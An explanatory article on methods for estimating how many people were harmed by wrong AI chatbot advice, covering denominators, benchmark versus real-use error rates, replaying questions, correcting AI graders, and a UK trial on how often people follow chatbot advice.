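# Estimating how many people were harmed by wrong AI advice when records are missing

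## What is being counted, and why most of it goes unseen

Advisory AI means any artificial intelligence system that gives advice a person then decides whether to follow. The most familiar examples are general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of their answers are wrong, and some people who act on the wrong answers are harmed. Nobody keeps a full count of these people. Anyone who wants to estimate their number afterwards must first decide whom to count, then use methods from drug safety, survey research and statistics, because many of the conversations no longer exist.

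Many people ask AI for advice, and this use is fairly well documented. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI tools for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's provider, Anthropic, sampled about 639,000 conversations from different users and found that in roughly 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some concerned medication doses, infant care or credit card debt.

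### A person between the answer and the harm

When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the injury happens at the same time and place as the machine's action. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) treats self-driving cars as the one AI domain where measurement mostly works, because companies must report crashes, records of miles driven exist, and regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. By contrast, a person who gets advice from an AI may take a tablet or cancel an appointment hours or weeks after reading the answer. Any injury happens away from the system and looks to a doctor like the same injury from any other cause.

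*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His physicians learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, once he was lucid enough to describe the substitution, and they could not retrieve the conversation. Had he not mentioned it, his file would have shown only a bromide poisoning. A clinician's bad advice usually leaves an entry in a chart, according to the paper, and a harmful drug can generate an adverse-event report, but chatbot advice rarely leaves either.

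### Five counts that people confuse

A count of people "affected" by bad AI advice could refer to any of five groups: people exposed, who asked about something the system could get wrong; people who received wrong advice; people who acted on it; people harmed as a result; and people whose harm was recorded. Each group is normally smaller than the one before it, and cases go unseen at each step for a different reason.

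Only the provider can count exposed people directly, because only the provider holds the logs (stored records of conversations). Once the provider or the user deletes a log, nobody can count that user directly. Outsiders can use surveys, but a poll like KFF's covers health advice in general and doesn't identify the people who asked about one particular medicine.

Counting wrong advice requires comparing each answer with a standard. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this under test conditions in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*. They built 1,100 tasks from real consultations between physicians and specialists, had specialists rate the possible actions, and tested AI systems on the tasks. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. These percentages don't measure how many patients AI advice injures, because no patient acted on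 the test answers. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test or treatment. Users can easily miss an omission, so they are unlikely to complain about it.

A reviewer who can read a conversation may still mistake wrong advice for right if the user's earlier chats are missing. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another AI model score the safety of the health answers. Where a user had revealed relevant facts in earlier chats, the model scored the answers again with those facts supplied. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe on their own were then scored unsafe for that user.

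People act on advice outside the chat, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts give them little insight into what people did afterwards. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, as Raynes and Maese did for the polling company Gallup in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. Of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% reported that it had led them to skip a visit to a provider. This figure doesn't show how many were harmed, because some of those visits may well have been unnecessary. In the same survey, 11% reported receiving advice they thought was unsafe, which leaves out everyone who received unsafe advice and believed it.

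Harm is even harder to count, because someone has to connect the outcome with the advice. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a user who receives a delayed diagnosis after a chatbot wrongly reassures them about their symptoms. That user may never think back to the exchange. Others blame the chatbot for an illness they would have had anyway.

The last step is recording, which few laws require. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents. The two American laws apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system, so neither would cover one household's overdose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems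 for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China, where providers must report illegal content to the government. For comparison, they cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. These collisions have trained witnesses and an established place to report them.

### An invented case with known answers

No real episode has data for all five counts, so the case below is invented, and later sections test each method against it. In this case, a chatbot gives some users the wrong dose for one medicine over a period of 60 days.

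| Count (invented figures) | People | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the medicine | 40,000 | |
| Received the wrong dose | 10,000 | 25% |
| Acted on it | 3,000 | 30% |
| Came to harm by doing so | 150 | 5% |
| Appear in a report | 9 | 6% |

The final percentage is the reporting fraction, the share of real cases that reach a given reporting system. In practice, an investigator would start with the 9 reports and might get the 40,000 figure from the provider, but would not know any of the three figures in between.

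Real cases like this scenario have been alleged. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a ChatGPT user, in a case involving her epilepsy medicine.

### Denominators, error and bounds

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. In the invented case, the 150 injuries are 0.375% of the people who asked, 1.5% of those who received the wrong dose and 5% of those who acted on it. All three rates are correct, but they use different denominators. A company defending itself would presumably quote the lowest rate, while a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the highest.

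Santoro calls the wider difficulty the denominator problem. People count AI harms without knowing how many opportunities for harm there were. Suppose the invented chatbot's 9 reports become 18 over the next 60 days. The advice may have got worse, the number of users may have doubled, or doctors may have started asking patients about chatbots. Without a denominator, nobody can tell these explanations apart. It is also not obvious which denominator to choose. For AI in hospitals, Santoro lists three candidates: every output a system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, and every patient encounter where a system is active. Each would give a different rate for the same harms.

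The choice of what to count can change a figure greatly. In the donated ChatGPT histories, 21% to 26% of health conversations contained a high-risk answer, depending on the country. Counted by person, 52% to 62% of users had at least one such conversation, because most people ask more than once. The Gallup survey has a similar discrepancy. Raynes and Maese project their 14% to 14 million American adults, which implies a base of about 100 million people. Yet West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), announcing the same research, puts the number who have used AI for health advice at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The percentage may be sound, but the number of people is uncertain by about 5 million until someone explains the base.

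Estimates can also miss the truth in two quite different ways. Chance error arises because a sample happens to contain a few too many or too few people of some kind, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Statisticians usually express it as a 95% interval: a range calculated so that, if they repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the interval is approximately

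*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With KFF's 32% and 1,343 respondents, this gives a margin of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. KFF publishes a margin of 3 points, which allows for its more complicated sampling design, so the interval runs from 29% to 35%.

Bias is error that pushes in one direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had 15,555 health conversations, enough to make chance error fairly small. But the conversations came from paid online workers willing to hand over their chat histories, and those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male. Ten times as many such volunteers would narrow the 95% interval, which covers only chance error, without bringing it closer to the figure for each country's population. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore warn against reading their rates as national ones. For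 most questions about unseen harm from advice, bias is likely to be a larger problem than chance error.

Some intervals come from the analyst's judgement rather than from sampling. When an estimate relies on patchy sources, Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst choose an uncertainty factor *u* and take the 95% interval to run from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 150 injuries would have an interval of 75 to 300. Because the analyst chooses the factor, the interval is only as reliable as the analyst's judgement.

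A lower bound is a figure that the true number cannot fall below. If the 9 reports in the invented case are genuine and concern different people, at least 9 people came to harm. Counting reports without checking those conditions can greatly overstate the number of cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a news-based incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for chatbot cases involving self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained. The invented case also has an upper bound of 40,000, because no more than that many people asked. The range from 9 to 40,000 is too wide to be a good answer, but it is a starting point, and later sections describe methods for narrowing it.

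### Turning a worry into a countable question

The question "How dangerous was the chatbot's advice about this medicine?" has no numerical answer because it leaves out what to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose a form in which the analyst specifies four things: a Subject (who or what is at risk), an Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a Risk event (the harm to count) and a Timeframe. The analyst then asks how many risk events occurred in that period among subjects that had that opportunity. The Subject and Opportunity together define the denominator, and the Risk event defines the numerator.

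For the invented case, the question could be how many users of the chatbot (Subject) who received the wrong dose from it (Opportunity) were injured by following that advice (Risk event) during the 60 days (Timeframe). The answer is 150 out of 10,000. If the Opportunity becomes "asked about the medicine", the answer is 150 out of 40,000, and if the Risk event becomes "took the wrong dose", the count rises to 3,000. The Timeframe is ambiguous because someone who read the answer on day 59 and took the tablets for a month might fall ill well after day 60. The analyst must therefore state whether the period limits when the advice was given or when the injury occurred, and here it limits when the advice was given.

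The unit being counted needs the same care. The worked example in Mengesha and colleagues' paper estimates that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The estimate counts conversations, and one person may have had many. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people. The invented dosing error could be recorded as one incident in one database and 150 in another, even if each database's rules were applied correctly.

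### Who needs which count

Regulators need the number of people harmed to decide how urgently to intervene. To tell whether a system is getting worse or just being used by more people, they also need the number exposed. The share of exposed people who received wrong advice may be better for comparing two chatbots, because it does not depend on how cautious each chatbot's users are.

Most court cases begin with one person. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a dispute over what happened to a single plaintiff. Totals become important when many claimants sue together or a settlement has to cover people who have not yet come forward. The relevant total is then the number of people harmed. Counting everyone who received wrong advice would overstate it, by a factor of almost 67 in the invented case.

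Insurers want to know how many injuries will turn into claims, and how many to expect per thousand users. Several appear unwilling to guess. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

A provider that discovers the dosing error first has to work out whom to warn. The figure of 150 is of little help, because the provider does not know who those people are and because the other 2,850 people who acted on the answer may still be taking the wrong dose. The 7,000 who received it and have not acted might yet do so. The provider therefore needs to identify the accounts of all 10,000 people who received the wrong answer. If it has deleted the logs that would identify them but still knows who asked about the medicine, it can warn all 40,000, though this would alarm 30,000 people whose answer was right.

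## When advice counts as wrong

Wrong advice is an answer that fails a stated standard of correctness for that person at that time. To find the 10,000 people who received the wrong dose in the invented case, an investigator has to compare each answer with such a standard, which might be the leaflet sold with the medicine, a national guideline or the judgement of a panel of doctors. The investigator has to state which standard was used, the date from which it applied and which facts about the user the answer should have taken into account. Changing any of these can change the count for the same conversations.

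Factual errors are the easiest failures to recognise, such as a chatbot recommending four tablets a day when the medicine's leaflet allows two. An answer can also be accurate but omit something the user needed, such as a warning not to combine the medicine with a common painkiller. Omissions are harder to count because the investigator must first decide what a complete answer contains.

Advice can also be right in general but wrong for the person who asked. The usual adult dose of a drug may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. If the user mentioned the disease, in this chat or an earlier one, the answer was wrong even though the system had the relevant facts. If the user never mentioned it, a reviewer could still count the answer as wrong for that person, or could ask only whether the chatbot should have checked. An estimate of harm probably needs to count the answer as wrong, since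 the dose is dangerous whether or not the user disclosed the disease. A judgement about the provider's conduct may need to consider only whether the chatbot should have checked.

Finally, correct advice can become wrong later. Suppose the invented chatbot's dose had matched the leaflet until the manufacturer lowered the leaflet's dose on day 31 of the 60, and that the 10,000 answers were spread evenly over the period. An investigator who applied the new leaflet throughout would count 10,000 wrong answers, but only about 5,000 were wrong according to the leaflet in force when each person asked. The other 5,000 people might still need a warning, even though their advice was correct when they received it.

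### The English breast screening error of 2018

In 2018, applying a standard to the wrong period contributed to one of the largest overcounts in recent British public health. Officials had to estimate afterwards how many people a system had failed. Someone investigating a faulty chatbot has the same task, although this case did not involve AI advice.

On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer failure dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women in England, aged 68 to 71, without an invitation to their final breast screening. He said the failure might have shortened between 135 and 270 lives.

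Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, describes a quick check by David Spiegelhalter, a professor of risk at Cambridge. The screening programme claimed to prevent one early death for every 1,400 women screened. At that rate, screening 450,000 women would prevent 321 early deaths. Only about 70% of the women would have attended if invited, which reduces the estimate to 225, within Hunt's range.

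This agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. The columnist Hammond (2018), in *private eye medicine balls 1470 april 13 2018*, inferred that Hunt and his officials had done the same sum and then turned the result into a range. If so, the check confirmed only their arithmetic. According to Hiom (2018), in *Breast screening error*, Spiegelhalter thought the claim of shortened lives was likely to be misleading, because the benefit of screening older women is disputed. He also estimated that missing the appointment might have spared up to 800 women harm, since screening leads some women to be treated for cancers that would never have caused them problems. Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist quoted by Hawkes, said there was no evidence about the effect of missing one screen at the end of 20 years of screening.

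These objections mostly concerned the effect of a missed screen. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why did the U.K. breast screening glitch go undetected?* reports a second check, in which Shama Sheikh and Peter Sasieni of King's College London examined the number of women involved. Women are due a screen every three years, so roughly a third of those eligible should receive an invitation each year. The yearly share was 34% to 38% among women aged 50 to 64, but it had been as low as 31% among those aged 65 to 70. The shortfall since 2004 added up to about 500,000 missing invitations. Sheikh and Sasieni used separate data, but they seem to have shared the government's assumption that women were owed invitations throughout that age range.

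That assumption was the main problem. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which the government commissioned after Hunt's statement, traced it to a service specification from November 2013. The document required screening units to keep inviting women "until they reach the age of 71". Public Health England, the agency that investigated the failure, used this standard in its public notice. But since the late 1980s the programme had selected women by calendar year, and a woman invited in the year she turned 68 was not normally invited again. The reviewers found no ministerial decision or consultation behind the new wording, and no notice of it to screening units. They concluded that the people who wrote it had misunderstood how the programme worked. Officials then applied the 2013 wording to screenings going back to 2009.

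The 450,000 was also too high by the officials' own standard. Hawkes traces it to an average shortfall of 50,000 invitations a year over nine years. The reviewers describe it as the highest possible number, chosen as a precaution, and note that it included women who had died or moved. Public Health England eventually contacted about 196,000 women, then found that it had included some 74,000 of them by mistake. That left 122,000. The reviewers examined those records and found that the answer still depended heavily on the standard:

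| Standard applied to the women contacted | Women who missed an invitation |
|---|---|
| 2013 wording, applied back to 2009 | about 122,000 |
| 2013 wording, applied only from November 2013 | about 67,000 |
| The programme's long-standing practice | about 5,000 |

The reviewers were not entirely sure of the choice. They accepted that a published specification might have entitled some women to expect another screen, but thought women were more likely to have relied on their invitation letters, which stated that routine invitations would stop. Even by the middle standard, about 129,000 of the 196,000 women contacted, or roughly 65%, had received a false alarm.

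With 5,000 in place of 450,000, Spiegelhalter's calculation gives two or three shortened lives instead of 225, leaving out any affected women who had died before the letters went out. His check could not have exposed the error because it started from the same figure of 450,000. A useful check has to test the assumption most likely to be wrong, which here was who was owed an invitation. The researchers running a trial of wider screening ages and a member of Public Health England's own quality assurance staff had already told the agency that the software was selecting women as designed. An investigator of a chatbot error should likewise ask a pharmacist which dose was correct on which dates before estimating how many people were harmed.

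### How researchers measure error rates

Once a standard exists, researchers can test AI systems against it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues described earlier, shows how many decisions marking requires.

The team started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians picked cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and specialists approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten specialties. Specialists also chose ten altered versions of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. The team listed the plausible actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated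 3 or less counts as an error of commission. Actions in between carry no harm rating. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. They found severe error rates of 2.9% to 24.6%, but these rates depend on treating each answer as a complete consultation. They acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Most of the severe errors were omissions, so a standard that penalised only harmful recommendations would give much lower rates. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, which made severe errors in 37% of cases. Every language model did better, so a system with a high error rate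 can still be safer than no advice.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. That range doesn't contradict the NOHARM results, since the questions came from patients instead of doctors and the physicians applied a different standard. Multiplying either range by a number of users would not give the number of people wrongly advised. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe the selected cases and should not be read as rates of events in real care.

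### Why a benchmark rate is not the rate in use

In a benchmark, the system usually receives a well-written description containing the facts it needs. People asking for help often leave some of them out. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

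Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind the choice.

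When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with about 1.8 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

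The transcripts are more useful than the final answers for counting wrong advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. On average, they failed to mention one about 31% of the time, compared with 5% when they had the full scenario. Using the 5% benchmark figure to estimate how many people received an inadequate answer would therefore give a number that is too low by a factor of about six. One reason may be that participants left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely.

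The rest of the gap arose after the models had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Under the definition used here, a person who ignores a correct suggestion has not received wrong advice, even if ignoring it leads to harm, so an investigator would not count them at this step.

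The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, released in spring 2024, and the trial ran from August to October of that year. Current systems are far more capable, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Someone who is actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less well.

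Some newer evidence suggests that the gap between system and user persists. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US doctors access to GPT-5.4 for some of the NOHARM cases. The doctors wrote better plans with it than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made and still scored below leading models working alone.

A benchmark rate can also be wrong because its mix of questions differs from the real one. If a share *w* of real questions belongs to each type, and the system gets a share *e* of that type wrong, then

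rate in use = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … , with one term for each type of question.

Suppose the invented chatbot gives the wrong dose in 60% of answers when the user mentions a tablet strength and in 10% when the user doesn't. If 30% of users mention it, the error rate in use is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, as in the invented case. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question would show 35%, and an investigator who multiplied that by 40,000 would report 14,000 wrong answers instead of 10,000. This benchmark overstates the error rate, whereas the one in the trial by Bean and colleagues understated it. For NOHARM, the direction of the bias is uncertain. Its cases puzzled primary care doctors, so they are probably harder than most questions from the public, but it also presents them more clearly than most of the public would.

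### Replaying old questions

If the answers no longer exist but the questions do, an investigator can send the questions to the system again and grade the new answers. This takes little work, and it tests the system on questions people actually asked instead of a benchmark's. It works perfectly for some older kinds of software. A program that computes a patient's heart risk from a fixed formula returns the same score every time, so investigators can recompute each score that a faulty version got wrong. Resending questions is much less reliable with a chatbot.

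The version that gave the advice may no longer be available. Providers regularly replace their models and change the hidden instructions, search tools and safety filters around them. In the invented case, the provider would presumably correct the dosing error as soon as it learned of it, and a replay on the corrected system might find no wrong answers. Researchers who kept a copy of an open-weight model such as Llama 3, whose files anyone can download, can run it again years later, but with a closed model they depend on the provider. Even when the model is still available, testing it through a programming interface may not reproduce the product that people used. When Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than in the automated tests, though the two rounds took place some weeks apart.

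Random variation is a separate problem, because chatbots generally choose their words partly by chance. Bean and colleagues describe two participants who sent very similar messages about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Replaying a question once therefore doesn't show what a particular user saw. The investigator can instead replay each question many times and use the share of wrong answers as the probability that the user received one.

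These probabilities are enough to estimate a total. If replaying the 40,000 questions in the invented case gave an accurate probability for each, and those probabilities averaged 25%, the expected number of wrong answers would be 10,000, and the true number would normally be within about 170 of that. But the investigator still could not tell which people to warn. If a question has a 25% chance of a wrong answer, replaying it a thousand times will not show whether the person who asked it got one.

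Cases are hardest when the users' questions are missing too. An investigator could write plausible substitutes or ask an AI model to simulate a user, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated users predicted real behaviour poorly. Their simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users or none chose the right course of action.

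Missing context causes similar problems even when the final question survives. A chatbot may have drawn on earlier chats or stored facts about the user, which are lost when the question is replayed alone. In the donated ChatGPT histories, restoring such facts turned many apparently safe answers into unsafe ones. Small changes in wording also matter. In NOHARM, every model scored lower on altered versions of the cases, although the right advice was the same.

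### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Doctors cannot easily read 40,000 conversations, so investigators increasingly use an AI model to judge the answers, whether original or replayed. How well this works varies greatly. Given NOHARM's list of rated actions, the automated grader agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which AI graders' agreement with one another on absolute scores was only 0.04 on a comparable scale.

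Even a good grader makes two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged rate therefore combines true and false flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

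Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The paper estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers judged by both people and the grader.

Suppose a grader has 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The table shows its results on the invented case and on a million messages, only 0.09% of which contain errors. The 96% and 0.09% figures come from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

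| | Invented case | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Actually wrong | 10,000 | 900 |
| True flags | 9,600 | 864 |
| False flags | 1,200 | 39,964 |
| False flags per true flag | 0.125 | 46 |

In the invented case, the grader flags 10,800 answers, or 27%. The correction gives (0.27 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.25, the correct share. Without the correction, the estimate would be 8% too high, which is small compared with most of the other uncertainties.

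With rare errors, the same grader produces 46 false flags for each true one. It flags about 4.1% of the messages, and reporting that figure would overstate the error rate more than 40 times. The correction still recovers 0.09%, but only if the specificity is known almost exactly. Suppose the investigator enters 96%. If the real specificity is 95.9%, the corrected rate more than doubles to 0.20%, and if it is 96.1%, the corrected rate falls below zero. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check almost 150,000 correct answers.

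Lee and colleagues also show how to put an interval around the corrected rate. Leaving out some small adjustments, the standard error is the square root of

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. People have checked *m*₀ right answers and *m*₁ wrong ones. With 200 of each in the invented case, the 95% interval is 25% plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 9,000 to 11,000 people. Grading more conversations would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

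The denominator in this formula makes estimates from a poor grader imprecise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) emphasises that the variance grows rapidly as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, the level at which flags carry no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in customer-facing AI agents, where a grader that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula can only return zero or a negative number.

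The calibration set must also resemble the answers under investigation. Lee and colleagues favour this correction partly because it can remain unbiased when the share of wrong answers differs between the two sets. But the grader's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that they can differ from one model to another. An investigator who calibrates a grader on a chatbot's current version and then uses it on answers from a retired one could introduce a new bias. The formula also doesn't correct mistakes in the standard itself. If the human reviewers are working from an outdated leaflet, the grader will be calibrated to agree with them.

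When errors are rare, having people read the flagged messages usually works better than relying on the formula alone. In the example, they would read about 41,000 messages instead of a million and find the 864 real errors. Dividing 864 by the sensitivity of 96% gives 900 errors in total. The investigator no longer needs an exact specificity, but still needs enough wrong answers to test the grader on to get a good estimate of its sensitivity. If those answers are mostly obvious factual errors, the estimated sensitivity will be too high for omissions, and the final count will be too low.

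## When a person counts as having acted on advice

Here, a person counts as having acted on advice if they did something, or left something undone, because of the advice and would otherwise have decided differently. Investigators need this definition because even an exact count of wrong answers would not show how many people acted on them. In the invented case, 10,000 people were told the wrong dose, but only 3,000 acted on it.

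The last condition is the difficult one because nobody can observe what a person would have done without the chatbot. Suppose the invented chatbot told five users that four tablets a day was the right dose of a medicine whose leaflet allows two.

| What the user did | What the user would have done without the answer | Acted on the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Took four tablets | Taken two, as the leaflet says | Yes |
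| Took four tablets | Taken four, on a relative's recommendation | No |
| Asked a pharmacist, who corrected the dose, and took two | Taken two | No |
| Asked a doctor, who approved four without checking, and took four | Taken two | Yes |
| Felt dizzy on four tablets but did not ring a doctor, because the chatbot had confirmed the dose | Rung a doctor | Yes |

The second user may well fall ill, but the chatbot did not change the decision. An investigator who asked only how many tablets people took would count this user anyway. If 500 of the 10,000 had already decided to take four tablets, the investigator would count 3,500 people instead of 3,000. Such users may be rarer than they seem, because someone who asks a chatbot about a dose usually has some doubt about it and might have read the leaflet if the chatbot had not answered confidently.

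The user who asked a doctor counts here as having acted on the chatbot's advice, because they would have taken two tablets if the chatbot had never suggested four. They would not count if the doctor would have prescribed four tablets regardless. The case is debatable, since one could argue that the decision became the doctor's, but how to divide the blame is a separate question.

A user who is wrongly reassured can act on the advice by not doing something, such as calling a doctor. These cases are probably the hardest to find later, because a call that was never made leaves no record. Other people follow advice only in part, by taking fewer tablets than advised or by calling the doctor two days late. They count too, since the advice changed their decision, but the investigator should record how much it changed.

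### The UK trial

The most direct evidence on how often people follow AI advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the UK AI Security Institute trial that also supplied the grader figures in the previous section. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the census, took part. Each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that area. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

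In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem. These versions differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, was told to suggest concrete steps, and could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control group chatted about a hobby or interest. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had been told to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the advice. About 95% came back, which left 2,190 people to analyse.

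Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The 95% interval for the difference was 10 to 22 percentage points. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. By topic, the share was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below 75.6%, so the topic figures presumably use a different base.

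People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. An AI grader rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. But Luettgau and colleagues did not recruit patients, and they note that most participants raised fairly low-stakes matters. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether someone would follow advice on how much of a medicine to take.

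### What the hobby group's answers reveal

Three in five people reported following advice even from a chat about their hobbies. GPT-4o offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in these conversations, and many participants may really have tried something it recommended. A "yes" can therefore mean something as minor as trying a new game. Other answers may have been inaccurate because, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

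The correction for imperfect graders from the previous section gives an idea of how much this could matter. Treat each participant's own answer as the grader, and assume that everyone who acted on the advice says so. If every "yes" in the control group was true and the other participants were equally accurate, the 75.6% needs no correction. If every "yes" in the control group was false, and the people who had not acted in the other groups gave false answers at the same rate, the corrected share is

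(0.756 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.40.

The true share of people who did what the chatbot suggested is probably between 40% and 76%. Some of them might have done it anyway, such as someone who started exercising after the chat. We can't tell how many from this trial, because every group in it talked to a chatbot.

The trial also recorded a single yes or no per person, although one conversation could contain many suggestions. If a conversation contained eight suggestions and a participant had a 16% chance of following each, independently of the others, the chance of following at least one would be 1 − 0.84⁸, or about 75%. A large share of people can therefore follow at least one suggestion even when the chance of following any particular one is low. An investigator of the dosing error needs the rate for that particular suggestion.

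### Following sound advice and following wrong advice

An investigator who applied the 75.6% to the 10,000 people in the invented case would estimate that 7,560 acted, two and a half times the true 3,000. Apart from the problems with self-reports, the trial measured responses to mostly sound advice. A second AI model checked each message before it reached a participant, and GPT-4o replaced any that the checker flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

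The filter was ethically right, but it left the trial with almost no examples of people deciding whether to follow harmful advice. Some less obvious errors may have got through. The experts who rated examples for training the filter often disagreed about what was harmful, and Luettgau and colleagues say they did not test whether the advice was technically accurate.

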